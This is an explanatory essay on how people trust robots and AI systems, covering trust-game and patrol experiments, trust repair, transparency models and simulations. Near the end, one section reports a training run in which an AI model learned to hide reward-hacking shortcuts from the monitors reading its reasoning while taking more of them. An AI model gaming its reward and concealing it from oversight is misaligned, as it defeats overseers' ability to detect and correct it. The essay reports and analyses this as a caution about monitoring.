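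The runner played well and kept its promises for two rounds. In the third and fourth rounds, it let the banker down in one of three ways:

- *Ability.* It ran into buildings and searched areas with no boxes.
- *Benevolence.* It mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings it could not share with the banker.
- *Integrity.* It collected as many boxes as before but sent back less than it had promised.

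The banker got back the same sum in each case. In the fifth round, the runner played well and kept its promise again.

| Measure | After the breach | Effect of the kind of breach | Effect of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rating | Fell | Fell most after the ability breach | None found |
| Benevolence rating | Fell | None found | None found |
| Integrity rating | Fell | None found | Marginal, depending on the breach |
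| Money lent | Fell | None found | More lent to the robot after the breach |

The integrity ratings gave some support to the idea that people judge robots by a separate standard. Participants rated the human's integrity higher than the robot's when the runner had played badly, but lower when the runner had broken its promise. The published figures give a p-value of about 0.055 for this pattern, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought a robot capable of betrayal.

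The result for money is also weak. The experiment had six combinations of partner and breach, with about seven people in each. Of the sixteen tests involving the type of partner, only the one for lending over time was significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The robot was also in the room, moving and speaking, while the human was out of sight. Some participants may have been puzzled that a robot would want to keep money.

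Ratings of integrity fell even when the runner was only clumsy. This could be a halo effect, but the lower ratings also made sense because the banker could not see the runner's earnings, and a clumsy runner might have been keeping some of the money too.

### Why the 2023 results differ

Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions*, found the opposite pattern. Participants rated the ability, benevolence and integrity of human and robot partners differently, but the amount of money they risked did not differ. Their stated willingness to be vulnerable differed only marginally. The drone experiment by Xie and colleagues had shown a similar gap between what people reported and what they did.

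The sample and the analysis are more likely to explain the change than the game or the three kinds of breach, which were much the same as before. The researchers had called their 2022 sample too small and said they were collecting more data. In 2023 they also used a hierarchical model, which estimates each participant's starting level of trust and so separates differences between people from changes within a person. Both steps make real differences easier to detect and would make a chance result, such as the larger loans to the robot, likely to disappear.

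Alarcon's report for the Air Force describes an in-person experiment with a similar pattern and shows which partner lost more trust. The robot lost more overall trustworthiness than the human after an ability breach, as the separate standard predicts. It also lost more after a benevolence breach, which does not fit the idea that people judge a machine's motives less harshly. After a broken promise, the human and the robot lost about the same amount.

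Alarcon attributes this to whether the banker could see why the return was low. A banker who watches the runner hit a wall or chase red boxes can interpret the low return through beliefs about machines. A broken promise comes without a reason that the banker could interpret in this way. In an online version, however, the human lost more overall trustworthiness than the robot even though participants could see the same reasons, so the explanation cannot be complete. Participants online never met their partner, which may have changed what they expected of it.

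People's emotional responses fit the separate standard better than their loans do. In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (2024), Alarcon's group compared emotional responses to the three breaches. According to Kox and colleagues' summary, people responded more negatively to a robot than to a human after an ability breach, but more negatively to the human after a breach of benevolence or integrity. People still take a machine's apparent motives into account, though. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) reports a trust game with about 400 players, in which people trusted AI agents less when the agents seemed cold.

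### An explosion caused by an error or a choice

Kox and colleagues object that robots in these experiments act as if they were greedy, which real robots are not. A more realistic robot might harm one person because it puts the team's mission first. They therefore compared an error with a choice made for a defensible reason.

The participants were 44 students, most of them Dutch, who played scouts in a simulated military patrol. They had to inspect an area as thoroughly and quickly as possible while following a partner who could detect explosives. Half followed a human soldier and half followed a four-legged robot. An experimenter in the next room steered both partners.

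Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner then blamed an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that the participant had been in danger. Every participant completed both missions, in varying order, and rated the partner three times in each.

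| Rating (1 to 5) | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Perceived benevolence recovered completely after the partner blamed its sensor and fell further after it described its action as a choice (p = 0.002). Perceived integrity recovered almost completely after the sensor explanation and hardly changed after the choice explanation.

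Ratings of the partner's ability partly recovered in both missions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected that admitting to a weak sensor would keep them low. Some participants seem to have separated the partner from its equipment, even when the partner was a robot. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". Everyone heard an explanation, so there was no comparison group without one, and some of the recovery may also have come from walking on without another explosion.

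The explanations differed in more than the cause they gave. The partner that blamed its sensor also said it had failed to advise the participant correctly, which is close to an apology, while the partner that chose the faster route admitted no fault. The latter also did not disclose its priorities until after the explosion, which could itself have made it seem less honest. It might have received better ratings if it had apologized for the choice or given an earlier warning.

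Soldiers may also respond differently from the students, because their training could lead them to accept more risk for a mission.

### No difference between partners, or too few people to see one

Ratings of the human and the robot did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.884), and they rose and fell in much the same way, as the social-actor hypothesis predicts. But with only 22 people per partner, this is weak evidence that people treat the two alike. After the choice explanation, for example, the average benevolence rating was 2.7 for both partners, but individuals varied enough that the true difference could be about 0.6 points in either direction. That is more than the 0.5 points by which the explanation lowered benevolence ratings.

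The human and robot partners also differed little. Both were on-screen characters who gave instructions and could not hear a reply. Participants rated the soldier's human-likeness at 2.71 out of 5 and the robot's at 2.20, so even the human seemed rather artificial. Kox and colleagues suggest that people might respond differently to a real soldier, who could also have died in the explosion, than to a real robot.

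The difference between the explanations is more reliable because each participant heard both. But the researchers warn that the sample is small for detecting how three dimensions change over time. They also could not measure reliance, since participants had to stay close to the partner whatever they thought of it. When asked whether they would take the partner on another mission, participants scored the partner that made an error slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

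### What a single trust score hides

A robot that tracked only the average of the three ratings would not detect the effect of the choice explanation. The average was 2.9 both after the explosion and after the explanation, because the gain in the ability rating cancelled the loss in the benevolence rating.

Models based on a record of performance also miss the difference, in their case because they have no input for an explanation. Guo and Yang's Beta model would predict equal trust in both missions and no recovery until the partner succeeds at something.

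The two explanations should also lead to different decisions. Suppose a robot leads a firefighter past a gas leak. If it did so to save time, she may still rely on it to measure gas but choose the route herself. If its sensor missed the leak, she may let it choose the route but carry her own gas detector. A robot that detects only that her trust has dropped cannot predict which she will do.

An experiment with a physically present robot shows how a single score can mislead researchers too. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Ching Guo (2026) had 40 people build figures from blocks. Half followed spoken instructions from a human and half from a humanoid robot. In both groups, the partner gave a wrong instruction in the second of three rounds and admitted it afterwards. Before the third round, the partner apologised,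 explained the mistake and promised to be more careful, then gave correct instructions.

| Rating | Human: rounds 1, 2, 3 | Robot: rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.32, 4.31, 5.96 | 6.19, 4.39, 5.81 |
| Benevolence | 5.39, 5.22, 5.58 | 3.36, 4.54, 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely | 6.10, 4.35, 5.70 | 4.71, 4.34, 4.92 |
| Average | 5.94, 4.63, 5.75 | 4.75, 4.42, 5.24 |

After the mistake, the average rating fell by 1.31 points for the human and only 0.33 for the robot, although the separate standard predicts that people are harsher on a machine's errors. Competence ratings fell by about the same amount for both, so the gap comes from the other two ratings. The robot's benevolence rating rose by 1.18 points, while willingness to rely fell by 1.75 points for the human and 0.37 for the robot, which had started much lower.

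People may have rated the robot as more benevolent because it admitted its mistake, or they may have warmed to it with time. The experiment did not include a group whose robot made no mistake, so we can't tell which. By the end, the robot's competence and benevolence ratings were fairly close to the human's, yet people were still clearly less willing to rely on it. Better opinions of a robot may therefore not lead to equal reliance. However, Guo measured willingness with a questionnaire, not with a choice that had consequences.

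### Why repairing trust gives mixed results

Researchers who study *trust repair* mostly test apologies, denials, explanations and promises. None has proved reliably better than the others. Kox and colleagues note that some studies found denials more effective after breaches of integrity and apologies more effective after breaches of ability, while others found the reverse.

One reason is that the trustor draws different conclusions from the same words after different breaches. An apology for an error suggests that the partner has noticed the problem and may correct it, while an apology for a deliberate choice confirms that the partner knowingly put something else first. An explanation can restore trust if it shows that the cause was a fault such as a loose cable, or reduce trust if it shows that the partner would do the same again.

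Whether a denial repairs trust depends on what the trustor can check. Someone who has watched a robot run into a wall will not believe that it steered well. The same person cannot see the robot's aims, so a denial of bad intent may be convincing. If later evidence contradicts that denial, it becomes a second breach of trust, this time of honesty. Experiments that give participants different amounts of evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether denials work.

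A review by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, summarised in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, found that apologies work better soon after the breach and that explanations work less well when the breach is severe. Researchers often test promises together with apologies or explanations, so the effect of promises alone is hard to determine. Guo's experiment has the same difficulty, because the robot combined three strategies and then performed well before anyone rated it again.

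Timing might explain an apparent conflict between the findings of Kox and colleagues and those of *When Robots Say No*. In the latter, a robot in a firefighting game refused to give the participant immediate help. Ratings of its integrity and teamwork rose over time if it explained the refusal and fell if it did not. The robot explained itself as it refused, whereas the patrol partner in Kox and colleagues' study did so only after the explosion. The breaches also differed, because a delay in a game is easier to forgive than walking someone towards a bomb.

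Some repair strategies improve how people feel more than what they believe. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested facial and vocal expressions after a robot's errors. People felt better about the interaction, but their beliefs about the robot's reliability and capability only partly recovered. Pessimistic participants cared more about whether the robot corrected the error. When the robot's job was to provide information, repair worked better if the robot also offered evidence, such as a photo of the workspace. Researchers could therefore find that repair succeeded if they asked people whether they enjoyed working with the robot, but not if they asked about its reliability.

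Verbal trust repair also becomes less effective with repetition. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* reports that Esterwood and Robert found none of the four repair strategies fully restored trustworthiness after three violations. This is reasonable, because a third identical apology is evidence that the robot's behaviour didn't change after the first two.

Fully restoring trust would sometimes be a mistake. The partner on the patrol put speed before the participant's safety, so it was accurate to rate the partner as less benevolent after its explanation. Someone who learned this and still trusted the partner as much as before would be overtrusting it.

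### Trust that is good enough for the task

Nicola Webb and Edmund Hunt propose in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that a team should instead keep trust at a level sufficient for the task, which they call *trust satisficing*, and adjust it before anything goes wrong. The level needed changes with the situation. A firefighter may trust a slow rover enough to let it map an empty building on its own, but not enough to let it decide whether to abandon a search and help an injured person.

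The robot would keep estimates of its own trust in each teammate and of each teammate's trust in it. It would infer a teammate's trust from behaviour, such as how often they override it, how closely they monitor it and how many tasks they delegate to it. If trust seems too low for the task, the robot can try to raise it, for example with an explanation, or a person can take over some of the robot's decisions so that the task requires less trust. If trust seems too high, the robot can warn its teammates about its limits.

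When a robot doesn't deserve more trust, handing control to the human is safer than apologizing to her. Suppose a task requires trust of 0.8, the firefighter's trust is 0.6, and the robot's real chance of success is 0.65. An apology that raised her trust to 0.8 would meet the requirement but leave her overtrusting the robot. If she takes over the difficult part instead, the requirement might drop to 0.6, and her trust can stay close to the robot's real chance of success.

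Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Webb and Hunt present it as an outline, and their project has tested only parts of it, including the explained refusal in *When Robots Say No*. In another experiment, 22 people each worked with two robots in an area of about 200 square metres, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication during the mission. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most, and one participant said that "once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

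A correlation among 22 people does not show that a robot could read one person's trust from their movements during a mission. The robots in that experiment did not use the measurement to change their behaviour. To test the central idea, researchers would have to compare how many survivors teams find with robots that manage trust and with robots that do not.

The robot would also need a separate target for each dimension. Webb and Hunt divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity, and use integrity to cover moral qualities in general. After the choice explanation on the patrol, integrity ratings barely changed, while benevolence ratings fell by half a point. A robot that combined the two would have underestimated how much the participant had come to doubt its concern for their safety.

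## Transparency: a ground of trust or a source of evidence

A robot is transparent to the extent that the people relying on it can see its reasons, its limits and its current state. Some researchers treat transparency as a quality that makes a trustee worth trusting, alongside ability, integrity and benevolence. Others treat it as a way for the trustor to find out about those qualities.

The two views have different implications when a robot is open about being bad at its job. Suppose a search robot tells the firefighter that its camera often misses people in thick smoke. She should trust the robot more if openness is itself a reason to trust, but if openness is a source of evidence, she should trust it less to search smoky rooms.

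### An extra term or more precise evidence

A model can treat openness as a reason to trust by adding a bonus for it:

trust = estimated chance of success + bonus for openness

A model that treats openness as evidence has no bonus. Instead, openness changes how much the firefighter learns from watching the robot. Statisticians measure how informative evidence is by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best new estimate is an average weighted by precision:

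new estimate = (*P*₀ × earlier estimate + *P* × evidence) / (*P*₀ + *P*)

Here *P*₀ is the precision of what she already believed, and *P* is the precision of the new evidence.

Suppose she initially expects the robot to succeed in 70 per cent of rooms. If the robot is opaque, she can hardly tell a thorough search from a lucky one, so *P* is a quarter of *P*₀. If it shows her what its camera picks up, *P* is four times *P*₀. The table compares this model with one that gives a transparent robot a bonus of 0.10 and leaves the precision unchanged.

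| What the evidence suggests | Opaque robot | Transparent robot, with a bonus | Transparent robot, with more precise evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeds in 90% of rooms | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| It succeeds in 40% of rooms | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The two models make nearly the same predictions for a reliable robot but very different ones for an unreliable robot. If researchers make a reliable robot more transparent and find that trust rises, the result fits both models. To tell the models apart, they also need to test an unreliable robot.

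One argument for the bonus is that it takes honesty to admit a fault. Suppose that half of all robots are honest, and that honest robots report 90 per cent of their faults and dishonest ones 30 per cent. When a robot reports a fault, the chance that it is honest rises from 0.50 to 0.75. But the report is evidence about integrity, so a model can include it in its estimate of integrity without a separate term. The gain disappears if engineers have built every robot to report its faults automatically.

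Openness can also let the firefighter step in before a mistake does harm. This lowers the stakes, so she can rely on the robot with less trust, but it doesn't make the robot better at searching. A model that already accounts for the stakes would count this benefit twice if it added a bonus for openness.

A model of artificial trust should therefore treat openness as evidence. A model of natural trust may also need the bonus for openness, because people may trust an open partner more regardless of what they learn from it.

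A single disclosure can also raise one dimension of trust and lower another. The robot that admits its camera fails in smoke deserves a lower rating for ability in smoky rooms and perhaps a higher one for integrity. In the patrol experiment by Kox and colleagues, benevolence ratings fell for the partner that openly said it had put speed first.

### What a robot can disclose

In 2014, Jessie Chen and others at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a scheme called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency. It has three levels, which *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* summarises as current state, reasoning and projected outcomes. The examples in the table are invented.

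| Level | What the robot discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing | It is checking the east rooms on the second floor |
| 2 | Why it is doing it | Its microphone picked up knocking there |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | It will finish in six minutes, with a 70 per cent chance of finding anyone present |

Knowing the robot's current state helps the firefighter interpret its results. If she knows a door blocked its way, she will not blame its camera for missing the people behind it. The robot's reasoning is evidence of its intention. A record of searched rooms would not show whether it skipped a room because the floor was unsafe or to save time.

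Forecasts are the easiest disclosures to check, because she soon learns the outcome, whereas she has no such simple check on the robot's stated reasons. Forecasts are more useful if they include the robot's uncertainty. Suppose the robot gives itself a 70 per cent chance of success in each of 50 rooms. If it succeeds in about 35, she can take its forecasts at face value. If it succeeds in only 20, she should treat a forecast of 70 per cent as closer to 40 per cent.

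Disclosure also takes up attention, and too much information can add to the mental load of a trustor who is already busy. A firefighter in a burning corridor, for example, may need only a warning that the robot's uncertainty is high.

Some disclosure can happen before a mission. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt suggest *trust priming*, which means surveying people's trust in a robot and then teaching them how it makes decisions and where it may fail. For example, a rescuer might imagine the robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, although its software runs a simple loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Learning this should stop the rescuer from counting imagined benevolence as a reason to trust the robot.

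Webb and Hunt want priming to prevent both overtrust and undertrust, and they accept that a team may need to lower its trust in a robot whose abilities no longer suit the task. This treats transparency as evidence. But they also expect people who understand a robot's decisions to trust it more. Evidence would justify that increase only if the robot was better than those people had assumed.

They cite an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which information about a chatbot affected how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people found it. If a briefing can do this, an inaccurate one can mislead a team. Teams that form in an emergency may have no briefing and have to judge an unfamiliar robot by their past dealings with the fire service or military branch that supplied it.

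### Whether explanations help people rely on the right advice

To test whether an explanation works as evidence, researchers have to record separately how often people follow good advice and bad advice. Suppose a robot answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 per cent of the time. The table gives invented results for three groups of people.

| What the robot gives | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
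|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| A persuasive explanation | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| An informative explanation | 85% | 40% | 71.5% | 77.5% |

The persuasive explanation makes people follow the robot more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their decisions improve slightly, but only because the robot is usually right. The informative explanation makes them follow the robot less often overall but decide correctly far more often. The persuasive explanation would score higher in a study that measured only trust, or only how often people followed the robot.

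In *When Robots Say No*, people rated the robot more highly when it explained its refusal, but these ratings do not show whether the explanation helped them rely on it at the right moments. The explanations that Mao and colleagues tested did not reliably change trust. They may have been useless, or they may have raised some people's trust and lowered others', and only a measure of reliance could show which.

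In the shopping experiment by Lee and colleagues, trust and team scores were higher with the robot that showed which items it couldn't pick up. Showing this may have helped the teams divide the work. But that robot also learned what its partner could do, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from openness.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* also summarises two studies from 2024. Kox and colleagues found that transparency can prevent overtrust by setting realistic expectations and prevent undertrust by clarifying unexpected behaviour. Transparency should have both effects if it works as evidence. Tower and Brooks found that a robot preserved 41 per cent more trust by acknowledging a failure proactively than by explaining it reactively, which is an improvement only if the robot still deserved the trust.

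The most informative experiment would give some people a reliable robot and others an unreliable one, and provide explanations to half of each group. If explanations work as evidence, those who receive them should follow the reliable robot more often, and the unreliable one less often, than those who don't.

### Transparency in a simulated team

The simulation, published in March 2026, varied transparency and reliability independently, but all of its people and robots were simulated. In each of its main scenarios, five people and five robots share tasks for 2,000 steps of about a minute each. Each person has a trust score from 0 to 100, which changes when that person sees a robot succeed or fail, or receives a message from one. The robots' transparency affects how those events change the score.

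In 2,430 runs of Ravi Kalluri's simulation of trust in robots, reliability accounted for 17.1 per cent of the variation in trust, transparency for 8.0 per cent, and the interaction between them for only another 0.3 per cent. If the simulated people had used transparency as evidence, it would have raised their trust in robots that were 90 per cent reliable and lowered it in robots that were 40 per cent reliable, and the interaction would have been large. Instead, transparency raised their trust by about the same amount however reliable the robot was. This result follows from the rules Kalluri wrote for the simulated people, so it is not evidence of how real people respond.

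Kalluri compared the simulation with real data from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. The correlation between transparency and trust was 0.38 in the simulation and 0.45 in the meta-analysis. But 0.45 is the meta-analysis's figure for robots' attributes as a group, and Kalluri also used it as the benchmark for warmth and communication. He had also set the rate at which trust grows to fit the same meta-analysis, so the comparison was not a fully independent check. Only four of the eight factors he tested fell within the expected range.

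The simulation's most striking result is that people trusted an unreliable robot the most:

| Scenario | Reliability | Transparency | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 30% | 70 | 73 | 33% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50% | 50 | 59 | 51% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 80% | 20 | 38 | 64% |

Kalluri concludes that long contact with unreliable automation can inflate trust. But trust in the unreliable robot was 50 points higher than trust in the reliable one at the start of the run and 35 points higher at the end. The gap narrowed, so the final difference came from the starting values.

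It is still odd that trust did not fall when the robot failed at most tasks. The rules make each failure count for more than each success, yet the total increases in trust over the run were almost twice the total decreases. Guo and Yang's Beta rule, with the gains used earlier (20 for a success and 50 for a failure), predicts that trust in a robot that succeeds 40 per cent of the time will settle at 0.21. That is 21 on Kalluri's scale, whereas the simulation gives 73. Only data from people working with an unreliable robot could show which rule is more accurate.

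Kalluri also suggests that transparency helped the low-trust team succeed because people could verify what the robots did. But when he varied one factor at a time, transparency accounted for no more than 3 per cent of the variation in task success, while reliability accounted for 93 per cent. The low-trust team probably did best because its robots were the most reliable.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

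Disclosure is useful evidence only if it matches what the machine does, and training can make the two differ. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

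Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that during training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an increase consistent with the features of its solutions. The number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often hacking words appeared would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

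In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same throughout. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any production model's training, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A fire brigade could make the same mistake by docking pay for every missed room that a firefighter reports. Firefighters would report fewer missed rooms but might miss just as many. In the precision model, the brigade would also have to lower *P*, since a report of a clean search would be weaker evidence that no room was missed. Google avoids the problem by not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

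### Admitting ignorance

An AI model can also be transparent about its limits by declining to answer when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) includes this in an overall capability index, where factual accuracy counts for 10 per cent of the score and not guessing for 5 per cent. For questions a model cannot answer correctly, the firm measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

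Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates for the other models in the table. The overall scores are from November, except Gemini 4 Argon's, which is from October.

| Model | Overall score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
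| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

A trustor cannot infer from a model's capability how readily it will admit ignorance. Gemini 4 Carbon is nearly as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra but rarely guesses, even though the most capable of these four models guesses most and the least capable guesses least.

Guessing makes each of a model's answers weaker evidence. Suppose one model can answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest, while another can answer 50 and guesses on 4 per cent of the rest. The first gives 60 right answers and about 24 wrong ones, so 72 per cent of its answers are right. The second gives 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 96 per cent of its answers are right. The second model can answer fewer questions, but a user has better reason to believe the answers it gives.

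The second model also leaves 48 questions unanswered, compared with 16 for the first. If declining to answer carries no penalty, the second model is better whenever the loss from a wrong answer is more than about half the gain from a right one. Someone looking for ideas to check later may prefer the first model, but a firefighter who asks whether a leaking drum will explode if she sprays it with water should prefer the second, which more often declines to answer instead of guessing.
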